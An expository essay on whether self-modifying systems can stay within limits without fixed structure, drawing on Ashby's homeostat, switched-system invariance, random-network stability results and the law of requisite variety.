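# Whether self-modifying systems can keep bounded behaviour without invariant structure

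## What the question means, and the version of it that has a trivial answer

A self-modifying system is one whose operation changes the rule that part of it follows. A computer program that edits its own code is an example, and arguably so is an animal that learns. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) lists self-modification among the fundamental characteristics of living systems. People who build or study self-modifying systems usually want the behaviour to stay within limits while the rules change. An autopilot may retune itself in flight, but the aircraft should still not roll over. The question is whether behaviour can stay within limits if nothing in or around the system stays the same. On one reading, a short and almost trivial theorem answers it. The harder cases are systems that restrict their own changes in some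 way, where one can ask what imposes the restrictions.

### A system of four states

A *state* is everything about a system that, together with its rule, settles what the system does next. A *transformation* is a rule that sends each state to a next state. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on regulation in machines and organisms, works with a machine that has four states and three possible transformations:

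| Present state | Next state under R1 | Next state under R2 | Next state under R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | b | d |
| b | d | a | c |
| c | d | d | d |
| d | b | c | b |

Under R1, a machine that starts in a goes to c, then d, then b, and then alternates between d and b. Ashby insists on distinguishing two kinds of change. The step from a to c is a change of state, which is the machine's behaviour. Replacing R1 with R2 changes the machine's way of behaving. In the textbook, an experimenter or some other outside factor makes that replacement by turning a switch. The machine becomes self-modifying once its own state turns the switch, for example if it swaps R1 for R3 whenever it arrives in d. *Dynamic Level Sets* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which a system is self-modifiable if it can add, replace or delete its own rules.

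Whether a change counts as *self*-modification depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, gives the example of training a neural network. An optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's numerical weights, changes the network from outside. If the boundary includes both the network and the optimiser, the same change may count as self-modification. Koch also distinguishes the rule, the mechanism that changes the rule, and the criterion for keeping or rejecting a change. A system may change one of these without changing the other two.

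The four-state machine has twelve possible pairs of state and current rule. If it turns its own switch in a definite way, one unchanging transformation acts on all twelve. According to the notes *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, Ashby later concluded from an argument of this kind that no machine strictly changes its own rule. So something is always constant, even if it is only the law that governs the whole. But this does not by itself keep the machine within limits, because an unchanging law on the twelve pairs can still take it into any of the four states.

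*Bounded behaviour* is behaviour that never leaves a specified set of acceptable states, here called B. For a living thing, B is roughly the set of states in which it is alive. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* gives the example of a mouse that meets a cat and may change posture or even lose an ear and still count as surviving, while states such as being in four pieces lie outside B. Whoever asks the question chooses B, and a system can be bounded with respect to one set and unbounded with respect to another.

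### Three senses of "invariant"

Writers on this subject use "invariant" for at least three different things, and arguments go wrong when one of them stands in for another.

An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside. Under R1 and R3 the set {b, c, d} is invariant, because neither rule sends any of these states to a. Ashby gives the example of a cube tilted by 5° and let go. It rocks through many positions, but its tilt never exceeds 6°, so the positions with a tilt of 6° or less form an invariant set. A cone balanced on its point soon tilts past 6°.

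A *preserved property* is a property of the rules that every permitted modification leaves true. "Sends none of b, c and d to a" is such a property if the machine only ever swaps R1 and R3. The property still allows a good deal of change, since 4 × 3³ = 108 of the 4⁴ = 256 possible transformations on four states have it. A system could eventually rewrite every entry of its table and keep the property at each step.

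A *protected part* is a component that the system cannot change. If the machine can turn its switch but cannot rewire what the switch selects, the three rules are protected. Protection alone guarantees little, because a machine permanently locked into R2 has a fully protected rule and still goes to a the first time it is in b.

A system can therefore have a protected part and still be unsafe. It can also preserve a property that no protected component enforces, though there must still be a reason why every modification preserves it. The system's dynamics may also produce an invariant set by accident. Something that stays constant although no part of the design protects it is an *emergent regularity*, and much of the disagreement about self-modifying systems is over how far one can rely on such regularities.

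### The result for unrestricted change

Suppose the system can start anywhere in B and any permitted transformation can be applied at any step. Then the system stays in B under every sequence of permitted transformations exactly when each transformation maps B into itself.

If every permitted transformation maps B into itself, a system that starts in B stays there by induction, because if it is in B after *n* steps, the next transformation keeps it in B. Conversely, if some permitted transformation T sends a state x in B to a state outside B, a system that starts at x and applies T first leaves B after one step.

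Engineers know this condition from switched systems, which jump between several given rules called modes. *Computation of the maximal invariant set of discrete-time linear systems* (2019) uses it to define invariance under arbitrary switching, requiring every mode to send each state in the set to a state in the set. When there are infinitely many states, they can't be checked one by one, so engineers look for a common Lyapunov function, a single function V that gives each state a number no mode can increase, whatever order the modes run in. The states with V below a chosen value then form a safe set, and *Verifying Switched System Stability With Logic* (2021) builds machine-checked proofs on such sets.

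If every transformation is permitted, only the empty set and the whole state space are safe. Any other set B has some state x inside it and some state y outside it, and the transformation that sends every state to y takes x out of B. In the four-state machine, fourteen of the sixteen sets of states are therefore unsafe.

The trivial answer is that a system that can transform itself without restriction stays bounded only if its state space is already bounded. A program that can rewrite eight bits of memory in any way will always hold one of 256 patterns, but we can't guarantee anything more specific. If the state space can grow, even that guarantee may fail. The same problem can arise without total freedom. If a system has four states and a single permitted rule takes it from a to b to c to d and back to a, the only safe sets are the empty set and the full set of states.

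The result still holds if the system can edit its own list of permitted transformations, because the theorem applies to the collection of all transformations that could ever be on the list. If that collection contains every transformation, the guarantee of bounded behaviour again rules nothing out. Keeping behaviour inside a smaller set requires some limit on which changes can happen or when.

### Weaker guarantees, and luck

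The theorem requires safety under every order of changes, but a particular run may stay inside B without it. Suppose the machine starts in d and the acceptable set is {b, c, d}. Either rule alone is safe from d, since the machine alternates between d and b under R1 and between d and c under R2. But applying R1 once and then R2 once takes it from d to b to a, which is outside the set. *Common Polynomial Lyapunov Functions for Linear Switched Systems* poses the general problem of when a property that holds under each rule alone also holds under arbitrary switching.

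The example also shows the limits of what a good record can prove. A machine that starts at d and runs under R2 for a million steps visits only c and d. It never uses the dangerous entry in the table, from b to a, so the record contains no evidence about that entry, and the next change of rule may bring the machine to b.

There is an intermediate case between luck and the full guarantee. Let {a, b, d} be the acceptable set, with c as the state to avoid. No single rule keeps the machine inside the set, because R1 fails at a, R2 fails at d and R3 fails at b. But at each of these states the other two rules are safe, so a procedure that checks the state and avoids the one bad rule can keep the machine away from c forever. *Discrete-time MPC for switched systems with applications to biomedical problems* (2020) defines a *switched invariant set* as one in which every state has at least one mode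 that stays inside, and gives an example with three modes, none of which keeps the system in the set by itself. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) uses the closely related term *controlled invariant set*. The rules need not share a safe property, but the procedure that picks among them must be reliable. If the system may revise that procedure without restriction, any rule can again be applied at any state, and the theorem applies as before.

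Restricting the order of changes can also keep behaviour bounded. If the machine starts in c and R1 and R2 strictly alternate, beginning with R1, it moves back and forth between c and d, even though the only safe set the two rules share is all four states. The machine is always in c when R1 is due and in d when R2 is due. Athanasopoulos, Smpoukis and Jungers (2017), in *Invariance in Constrained Switching Systems*, study linear systems with disturbances in which only certain sequences of modes are admissible. In these systems, stability does not necessarily imply that a single invariant set exists, but it does imply a weaker structure that they call an invariant multi-set. The theorem's conclusion that bounded behaviour needs a single set that every rule respects therefore holds only if the changes can come in any order.

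### Bounded is not the same as predictable

If a system's state is a number x between 0 and 1 and its rule is x → 4x(1−x), the state never leaves that interval. The product x(1−x) is never negative there, and its largest value is 1/4, at x = 1/2, so the next state also lies between 0 and 1.

It is nevertheless very hard to forecast. A starting value of 0.300 leads to about 0.448 after eight steps, while 0.301 leads to about 0.719. If we write x as sin²(πθ), each step doubles θ and drops any whole number, so a small error in θ doubles at every step until it is as large as the range itself. A measurement accurate to one part in a thousand therefore supports a forecast of about ten steps, and one accurate to one part in a million supports about twenty.

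A system can also be predictable without being bounded. The rule n → n + 1 on the whole numbers is perfectly predictable, but it eventually passes every finite limit. Under a guarantee of bounded behaviour, the state will be somewhere in B, but we may not know where. That is enough when the exact state doesn't matter, as is usually the case with a mouse's body temperature. Purposes that need more precision call for a smaller B.

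The same example can include self-modification if we replace the 4 with a number r that the system resets at each step by any method. As long as r stays between 0 and 4, every such rule maps the interval into itself, and the theorem guarantees that x never leaves. If r reaches 4.1 when x is one half, the next value of x is 1.025, which is outside the interval. If r then stays at 4.1, x becomes negative and decreases without limit.

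### What remains to be settled

Beyond the trivial case, three questions remain: what has to stay fixed, whether the system can maintain it by itself, and whether anyone has to design it.

Koch claims that whenever a system selects or judges a change in a determinate way, some criteria stay stable for that episode, though the system may revise them later. If that is right, selecting among changes requires something to be fixed at each moment, but perhaps nothing to be fixed permanently. Behaviour might still not stay bounded over many episodes, since each revision could loosen the criteria a little. Ashby argues that a regulator, the part of a system that keeps chosen variables within limits, can either be made by another regulator or survive some process of natural selection. The second way needs no designer, but it does need a process that removes the failures.

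Bukatin (2024), in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, calls the study of such properties "quite neglected". Besides a line of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI, he found one lightly cited 1995 paper on self-modifying nets, an extension of a standard graphical model of concurrent processes. When he asked on the forum LessWrong, in *What is known about invariants in self-modifying systems?*, the reply referred him back to MIRI. This was one person's search, and it probably understates what exists, because work on switched systems treats a closely related problem under another name. But those systems mostly choose among modes that an engineer wrote in advance, so "quite neglected" still seems a fair description of research on systems that invent their own rules.

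Bukatin also conjectures that invariants are easier to maintain when changes are gradual and continuous. A slightly altered version is unlikely to have an overwhelming advantage over the current one, and small differences are often easier to reason about. He suggests measures such as running new components slowly at first, or installing them in only a few copies of the system. He expects many invariants to hold only approximately, and thinks the system will have to discover and refine them over time, together with the people and other parties affected.

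The map with the adjustable r partly supports the conjecture. Any increase in r above 4 makes the interval unsafe, but at r = 4.001 the values of x that escape on the next iteration form a band only about 0.016 wide around one half, compared with about 0.16 at r = 4.1. A small mistake will usually take longer to do harm, so anyone watching has a better chance to reverse it. If nobody is watching, enough small increases in r lead to the same result as one large increase.

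Any self-modifying system can be compared with others by asking four questions: what may change, what stays fixed, what is bounded, and what happens when the fixed part is removed. For the machine that swaps R1 and R3, the rule may change, the list of two rules stays fixed, and the state remains in {b, c, d}. If R2 is added to the list, the machine can reach state a.

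## Ashby's homeostat, a machine that rewires itself at random

Ashby, a British psychiatrist, wanted to know how a brain can be a machine and still learn behaviour that suits its surroundings. A kitten may walk almost into the first fire it meets, but with experience it learns to sit where the fire warms it without burning it. To show that a machine could do something similar, Ashby built the homeostat, which he first described in 1948. It changes its own connections whenever one of its variables goes beyond a set limit, and no part of it calculates which change to make. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) gives the full account.

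### How the machine works

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that can swing to either side of a central position. The magnets' four angles are the variables the machine has to keep within limits. A wire on each magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at either end, and picks up a voltage that depends on the magnet's position. A valve circuit turns this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's distance from the centre. Each unit sends its current to the other three and back to itself, through coils that push each receiving unit's magnet one way or the other. When any magnet moves, it therefore changes the currents that move all four.

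Each current passes through two devices on its way to the coil, one that sets its direction and one that sets how much of it gets through. The sixteen currents therefore have 32 adjustable values. With some combinations of these values, the magnets move to the centre and return there when someone pushes one aside. With others, feedback amplifies a small deviation, and the magnets move away from the centre faster and faster.

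An operator can set these values by hand, but Ashby also gave each unit a stepping switch with 25 positions, each of which puts different components into the circuit. He took the components' values from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. A switch moves only when its own magnet has swung about 45° from the centre, where the current becomes strong enough to close a relay. It then steps to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back.

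The homeostat's settings are random only in the sense that Ashby chose them without regard to any problem the machine would face. Once the components are in place, the same starting state always leads to the same behaviour.

In one demonstration Ashby connected three units in a ring, so that unit 1 acted on unit 2, unit 2 on unit 3, and unit 3 on unit 1. The connection from 3 to 1 always reversed the direction of movement. He controlled the connection from 2 to 3 by hand, and a stepping switch controlled the one from 1 to 2. At first, when he pushed magnet 1 down, magnets 2 and 3 followed it down, and 3 then pushed 1 back up. He then reversed the connection from 2 to 3. A downward push on 1 now came back as a further downward push, and the movement grew until the switch reached a setting that restored stability. When he tested the ring again, magnet 2 moved in the opposite direction to magnet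 1, so the switch had reversed the connection between them, compensating for his change. A push comes back as a correction only if the number of reversing connections is odd, and the ring had one at first, two after Ashby's change and three after the switch's.

Ashby also tried complications that he had not thought of while building the machine. He joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, which made the system unstable. The switches stepped until the system was stable again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

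### Ultrastability

Ashby calls a system of this kind *ultrastable*. It has two feedback loops. In the fast loop, the magnets and currents act on each other continuously under one setting of the switches. The slow loop runs from the magnets to the switches and back to the connections. It operates only when a magnet passes its limit, and it changes the parameters of the fast loop. The machine doesn't compare settings or remember old ones. A setting stays until a magnet passes its limit, because nothing else triggers its replacement.

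Ashby compares the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round. The ordinary pilot responds to a small roll by increasing it, and keeps increasing it. A homeostat would also make the roll worse at first. But when the roll reached the limit, its switches would start to step, and the first suitable setting would bring the aircraft level. Adaptive controllers, which engineers developed for similar problems, mostly calculate their adjustments instead of stepping blindly through a list of settings.

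The limit triggers a change of setting but doesn't physically stop the magnet. Ashby therefore requires a living organism's triggers to lie well inside the range it can survive. Behaviour is bounded here if the variables stay within the survivable range during the search, and the switching rule alone does not guarantee that.

A setting that the machine keeps may also fail later, because the machine has tested it only along the path the magnets took. A push in another direction might still send them past the limit. Ashby admits that some retained settings are bizarre, such as those that keep the variables circling close to the limit. He argues that small random disturbances tend to remove these settings, because a disturbance easily pushes the variables over the limit and triggers a new search. A setting that holds the variables near the centre survives the same disturbance.

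### What stays fixed

The machine keeps its four angles bounded, while the direction and strength of its connections can change. The limits at 45°, the rule for when a switch steps, and the stock of 390,625 settings never change. This fixed structure is small. Ashby estimates that an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments to be stable, while the designer of an ultrastable one needs to specify only about six things.

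The homeostat needs both the switching rule and a stock that contains a workable setting, though. Without the rule, it is no better than the wrongly connected automatic pilot, and if no setting in the stock works, the switches step for ever. Ashby quotes the biologist Jennings on *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. When irritating particles reach it, *Stentor* bends away, then reverses its water current, then contracts into its tube, and finally swims off. Jennings concluded that such changes go on until one of them brings relief, "provided such a condition exists". How large a stock a regulator needs depends on the variety of the disturbances it faces.

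Ashby illustrates misplaced limits with a case, described by Boyd and Nie, of a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. At the age of one she fractured and dislocated her elbow and did not complain. Several times her mother smelled burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove. The damage was as great as it would have been for any child, but it did not make her change her behaviour.

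If the switches could change the limits as well as the connections, any setting that put the limits out of reach would end the search at once, wherever the magnets were. The machine keeps any setting that stops the switches from stepping, so it would keep one that only disabled the trigger just as readily as one that stabilised the magnets. The homeostat avoids this only because its switches have no connection to the relay's threshold.

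Even with the fixed parts intact, the machine can fail. Ashby imagines connecting it to a relay that releases a powerful spring when the magnets enter some arbitrary state. The homeostat would not avoid that state, because it gets no warning until the damage is done. It also has no memory, so when it adapts to a second environment, it usually loses its adaptation to the first and has to search again when the first returns.

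### Whether a determinate machine can reorganise itself

Ashby had already discussed in print a question the homeostat raised, which was whether a determinate machine can spontaneously change its internal organisation. *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (Ashby, 1947) begins by noting that this is commonly denied, though the nervous system seems to do it. Its physics and chemistry are strictly determinate, he argues, but it reorganises itself and its behaviour changes as a result. According to the notes *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, the paper was the first sustained use of "self-organizing" in print.

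His solution uses *step-functions*, variables that stay constant for a time and then jump to another value. Suppose a machine has two continuously changing variables, A and B, and a third, S, that takes only two values and jumps when A and B reach certain combinations. An observer who records all three finds a single rule, but one who sees only A and B finds two regular patterns of behaviour at different times, and nothing in A or B explains the change. Ashby concludes that people who call organisms determinate and people who call them spontaneous can both be right, if the first are talking about all the variables and the second about only some of them. He also proves a converse, that an isolated machine showing several regular ways of behaving must contain step-functions that interact with the observed variables.

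In the homeostat, the switch positions are the step-functions. An observer who records only the four angles sees the machine's rule change, with up to 390,625 rules possible, but one who also records the four switch positions sees a system of eight variables with one fixed rule.

Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, turned this into a general argument against self-organisation. He defined a machine's organisation as the rule *f* that takes each state to the next. To organise itself, the machine would have to make *f* depend on its own state *s*, so that in state *s* it follows a rule *f*ₛ. But then its next state, *f*ₛ(*s*), depends only on *s*, so we can write it as *g*(*s*) for a single fixed rule *g*. For example, the four-state machine might use R2 in states a and b, and R1 in states c and d. It then sends a to b, b to a, c to d and d to b, which is a single fixed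 table that differs from both R1 and R2.

The rule could depend on an outside input instead. The organisation would then really change, but the input would be changing it, not the machine. If we count the source of the input as part of the machine, we have a fixed rule again. *More on self-organisation varieties* quotes Ashby as concluding, "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense". A machine S can only appear to organise itself, and only when it is coupled to another machine x. The fixed rule then belongs to the larger machine S + x. In the homeostat, S is the magnets and their currents, and x is the set of switches.

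*W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* objects that most people mean something else by "self-organization". The objection seems fair. Ashby's argument is valid for his definition, but it shows only that the change of rule disappears when we draw the system's boundary widely enough. The rule for the magnets still changes, and someone who depends on them still needs to know whether they will stay within limits.

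### What the fixed rule guarantees

As with the four-state machine, a fixed rule for the whole does not by itself keep the homeostat within limits. Suppose each switch instead stepped while its magnet was inside the limits and stopped when the magnet was outside them. The machine would still have eight variables and one unchanging rule, but it would switch out of every setting that kept the magnets within limits and stay in those that didn't.

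Ashby sometimes made a stronger claim about fixed rules. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* quotes him as arguing that every isolated, determinate system with unchanging laws will develop organisms adapted to their environments. He reasons that systems in general go to equilibrium and that most states are not equilibria, so a system going to equilibrium selects a few states from many possible ones.

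This has two problems. First, some determinate systems never settle. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* gives the example of chaotic Hamiltonian systems, which are frictionless mechanical systems that can wander over nearly all of their possible states. Second, an equilibrium may be a bad one. A dead animal is closer to equilibrium than a living one, and the altered homeostat can come to rest with its magnets far outside the limits.

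An invariant set of the eight-variable machine protects the real homeostat. The set consists of a setting under which small deviations die away, together with all the deviations from which the magnets return without reaching 45°. From any of these states, the magnets stay within the limits, so no switch moves and the setting stays the same. The machine therefore remains in the set permanently if nothing disturbs it. The designer did not have to know which settings have this property, only to make sure that the switches would not change them. But the protection begins only when the machine reaches such a setting, which may take too long for a large machine.

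### Why random search fails on large systems

The homeostat could try all its 390,625 combinations in about eleven days, at a rate of one every two and a half seconds. A machine with a hundred such units would have about 10¹⁴⁰ combinations.

Ashby saw the difficulty and illustrated it with N parts, each with a probability *p* of becoming stable in any given second. If all of them have to succeed in the same second, the average wait is 1/*p*ᴺ seconds. With a thousand parts and *p* = 1/2, this is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If the parts succeed one after another, and each keeps its success while the next one searches, the average wait is N/*p*, which is 2,000 seconds or about 33 minutes. If they all search at the same time and each keeps what it finds, the last one finishes after about eleven seconds on average. The book gives about eight minutes for the second case and half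 a second for the third. Both figures are too low, but correcting them barely changes the contrast with the first case.

The same arithmetic applies to a machine that has to suit several environments. Ashby repeatedly switched one of the homeostat's connections by hand between two positions, and the machine kept changing until it found a setting that was stable in both. If a setting has one chance in ten of suiting any one environment, and the machine takes a second on average to find a setting that suits one, then finding a setting that suits three takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty takes over 300 billion years.

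These calculations take the chance of success for each part as given. Gardner (1968), in *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems*, a report written under Ashby's guidance, tested how connections between the parts affect the chance that the whole is stable. He generated random linear systems, in which the rate of change of each variable is a weighted sum of all the variables. Every variable would return to rest if left alone, and the weights of the connections were random numbers between −1 and 1. When nothing forced any of the connections to be absent, stability quickly became rarer as the system grew:

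| Variables | Systems with no missing connections | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 192 | 75% |
| 3 | 152 | 55% |
| 4 | 49 | 33% |
| 5 | 36 | 25% |

The samples are small because a computer of the time took more than a minute to check a single system of ten variables. Gardner then varied the share of connections that were absent. In systems of ten variables, stability changed abruptly when about 85% were absent, which leaves about fourteen of the ninety possible connections. The systems were almost certainly unstable below that share and almost certainly stable above it. Weintraub and Makridakis (1971) extended Ashby's work in *On the synthesis of general systems* and found that the probability of stability falls exponentially with the number of variables.

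For very large random systems, an approximate formula gives the stability threshold. Suppose there are *n* variables, each of which returns to rest at rate 1 when left alone. Each possible connection is present with probability *C*, and the strengths of those present have mean zero and root-mean-square value *s*. The system is almost certainly stable if *s*√(*nC*) is less than 1 and almost certainly unstable if it is greater. Stability depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix of weights, which determine whether each basic pattern of motion grows or decays. Random connections alone spread the eigenvalues over a disc of radius about *s*√(*nC*) around zero in the complex plane. Because each variable returns to rest at rate 1, the whole disc shifts one unit to the left. The system is stable if the shifted disc lies entirely to the left of zero. With *s* = 1/2, the condition is *nC* < 4, so each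 variable must take input from fewer than four others on average, however large the system is.

A larger homeostat with dense, strong connections would therefore have more settings to search, and a far smaller share of them would be stable. This result applies to random connections, and a designed system can be large, dense and stable. But Ashby chose not to design the homeostat's settings, so that the machine could find its own.

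Dividing a system into separate blocks improves the odds of stability. Half of Gardner's four-variable systems with a quarter of their connections absent were stable, so three such blocks, if independent, would all be stable one time in eight. Together they form a twelve-variable system with about 80% of its connections absent. According to his threshold, even a ten-variable system with connections that sparse, scattered at random, is almost certainly unstable. Each block can also search separately and keep a stable arrangement once it finds one, as in the faster cases of Ashby's arithmetic.

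But Ashby thought that a collection of wholly independent parts could not represent a complex organism in a complex environment. He turned to intermediate systems, in which parts affect each other at some times and not at others. Any such system needs a way to protect earlier successes while other parts are still changing, and the homeostat has none. So a system that searches part by part has to preserve some separation between its parts, as well as its limits and its switching rule.

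### Machines that settle by themselves

Later work studied *self-modifying automata*, simpler abstract machines of the same general kind. They have discrete variables, and their internal organisation changes whenever external conditions vary. After some initial steps they repeat a loop indefinitely. The loop usually has length one, so the machine stays at a fixed point. A network of related machines, with initial states and functions chosen at random once and for all, has also driven a physical homeostat. It settled only at fixed points, even after the power supply was reversed or a motor was disconnected.

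Part of this behaviour follows from finiteness. Suppose a determinate machine has constant inputs and N possible states, counting everything that can change in its rule. After at most N steps it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats the same loop for ever. This is true whether or not the machine modifies itself.

Finiteness does not explain why the loops are so short. Suppose a machine has a million states, and we pick the next state for each one independently and at random. The loop it ends in averages about 630 states, and it ends at a fixed point only about once in 800 starts. Machines that usually stop at fixed points must have some further structure. They probably change only in response to something outside them, so the rule stops changing once the outside stops varying. The homeostat's switches stop for a similar reason, when no magnet is past its limit.

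A loop may also consist entirely of bad states. If none of the homeostat's settings works, its switches can cycle through the same positions forever, with one magnet or another repeatedly passing its limit.

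## The law of requisite variety and a regulator that changes itself

The homeostat could adapt only if its stock of settings contained one that worked. Ashby's law of requisite variety gives a minimum size for such a stock. *Variety* is the number of distinguishable states or actions something has, often given as a logarithm in bits, so eight possible actions make three bits. The law sets a lower limit on how many different outcomes a regulator lets through, given how many disturbances it faces and how many responses it has. It applies to both fixed and self-modifying regulators, as long as we can say what counts as a disturbance, a response and an outcome.

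### Counting disturbances and responses

Ashby sets regulation out as a table in which each disturbance meets a response and the two together decide the outcome. For example, take a dial with nine positions, numbered 0 to 8. A disturbance moves the pointer to one of them. The regulator sees where the pointer is and can turn it forward by 0, 3 or 6 places, going from 8 round to 0. The table gives the pointer's final position:

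| Response | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn by 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Turn by 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Turn by 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The law depends on the condition that two different disturbances produce two different outcomes if the regulator reacts to both in the same way. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* makes this condition central to its account. The dial meets it because no row of the table contains the same number twice.

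With nine disturbances and only three responses, the regulator must give the same response to at least three disturbances. By the condition, those three lead to three different outcomes, so no strategy can reduce the number of outcomes below three. The regulator can reach that limit on this dial. It turns the pointer by 0 if it starts at 0, 1 or 2, by 6 if it starts at 3, 4 or 5, and by 3 if it starts at 6, 7 or 8. The pointer then always ends at 0, 1 or 2.

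In general, *n* disturbances and *m* responses leave at least *n*/*m* outcomes. Taking logarithms gives V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R), where D is the disturbances, R is the responses and E is the *essential variables*, which must stay within limits for the system to count as surviving or succeeding. On the dial, subtracting 1.585 bits of response from 3.17 bits of disturbance leaves 1.585 bits, or three outcomes. Bounded behaviour requires all the outcomes to lie in the acceptable set B, so B must contain at least *n*/*m* states. If only two positions on the dial were acceptable, at least one disturbance would always take the pointer outside them.

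Some disturbances die away without any response. Suppose that before the regulator acts, springs pull the dial's pointer back to 0, 3 or 6, whichever is nearest at or below it. The nine disturbances then leave the pointer in only three possible positions, and the regulator can bring it to 0 from each of them with one of its three turns. Principia Cybernetica Web calls this *buffering* and accounts for it by subtracting a constant K, so that V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

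A regulator can work with less variety than the disturbances it faces, as the dial with springs shows, although many writers put the law more strongly and say that it needs at least as much. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium that has only two actions, moving at random more or less. It still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment, because its blind movements are usually enough to bring it somewhere better.

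### Knowing which response to use

A large stock of responses is no use to a regulator that can't tell which one to choose. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* gives a form of the law, which it credits to Aulin, that takes this into account:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

H is entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity, measured in bits. When all possibilities are equally likely, it equals the logarithm of their number. H(E) is the uncertainty that remains in the essential variables, H(D) is the uncertainty about the disturbance, and H(R) is the uncertainty about the response. H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response once the disturbance is known. It is zero for a regulator that always responds to the same disturbance in the same way, such as a thermostat that turns the heat on whenever the temperature is too low. If the responses are independent of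 the disturbances, it equals H(R). K is again the buffering.

Without buffering, the inequality follows in three steps:

1. Learning the response cannot on average make us less certain of the outcome, so H(E) ≥ H(E|R).
2. Under any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes, so H(E|R) = H(D|R).
3. The uncertainty about a disturbance and response together is the same whichever we learn first, so H(D|R) = H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

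Suppose the nine disturbances on the dial are equally likely. A regulator that turns the pointer by 0, 3 or 6 at random has H(R) and H(R|D) both equal to 1.585 bits. These cancel, so the limit is 3.17 bits, the same as with no regulator. If the regulator detects only whether the pointer is below 3, and uses one turn when it is and another when it isn't, the limit is about 2.25 bits. The homeostat starts with no more information about the disturbance than the random regulator has, but because it keeps a setting that works, its final setting depends on the disturbance. It gets the missing information by searching, which takes time.

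The difference H(R) − H(R|D) is how much information the responses carry about the disturbances. Apart from buffering, a regulator can remove at most that much uncertainty from the outcomes. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, connects this with the tenth theorem in Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. He noticed the connection only after he had found the law. Under Shannon's theorem, a channel that carries corrections to a message received with errors can remove no more noise than the amount of information it can carry. In Ashby's comparison, the disturbances are the noise, the regulator is the correction channel, and the message is a constant because the essential variables are supposed to stay the same.

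### A regulator that adds to itself

A self-modifying regulator can increase its variety by writing new responses. For example, a hypothetical regulator that faces nine disturbances with three responses, and meets the law's condition without buffering, lets through at least three outcomes. If it writes six more responses, the law allows it to reduce the outcomes to one.

But the rewriting may also disturb the system. Suppose it leaves the machinery in one of four states, each of which changes how the outside disturbances act. There are now 36 combinations of disturbance and state. If the law's condition holds for all of them, nine responses leave at least four outcomes, which is worse than before the rewriting began.

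| Illustration | Disturbances | Responses | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewriting | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Six new responses, no side effects | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Six new responses, two possible side effects | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| Six new responses, four possible side effects | 36 | 9 | 4 |

Rewriting lowers the ratio of disturbances to responses only if it multiplies the responses by more than it multiplies the disturbances. The side effects of rewriting count as disturbances because they vary. If every rewrite left the machinery in the same condition, the outcomes in the table might change once, but the number of disturbances would stay at nine. It isn't enough for the regulator to detect which of the four conditions it is in, because it still has only nine responses for the 36 combinations of disturbance and condition.

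More responses do not make up for a lack of knowledge either. If the regulator's sensor can only sort the nine disturbances into three groups, at least three outcomes still get through, whether the regulator has nine responses or ninety. Principia Cybernetica Web notes that more variety also makes it harder to select the right response. A system that keeps adding responses therefore also has to improve its sensing and how it chooses among them, which means modifying the parts that decide how it uses everything else.

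### What the law takes for granted

A regulator can satisfy the law and still fail, because the law gives only a necessary condition. If we replace the turns of 0, 3 and 6 with turns of 0, 1 and 2, the regulator still has three responses and can still limit the outcomes to three, such as positions 0, 3 and 6. But it can no longer keep the pointer at 0, 1 or 2, because from position 4 it can reach only 4, 5 and 6. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists requisite variety as one of four things that anyone needs to be in control. The others are the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole.

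The law also depends on someone first deciding which outcomes count as different and which are acceptable. A regulator that can change that decision could satisfy the law by counting all nine positions as one outcome, while the pointer kept moving as before. Similarly, a homeostat that could move its own limits could stay within them without changing its behaviour.

The table of outcomes has to be fixed too. When a regulator's changes alter the table, we can sometimes restore a fixed one by giving each combination of outside disturbance and internal condition its own entry, as in the illustration with 36 combinations. Ashby used the same step to turn a machine with a changing rule into a larger machine with a fixed rule. But to fill in the larger table, we need a list of all the conditions the system could reach, and we usually don't have one for a program that writes its own code. We can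 then still say that some limit exists, but we can't calculate it.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem about the knowledge a regulator needs. Principia Cybernetica Web quotes its best-known statement: "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

In this setting, a system has several possible states, each with a known probability. The regulator responds to each state, perhaps partly at random, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. An optimal regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes.

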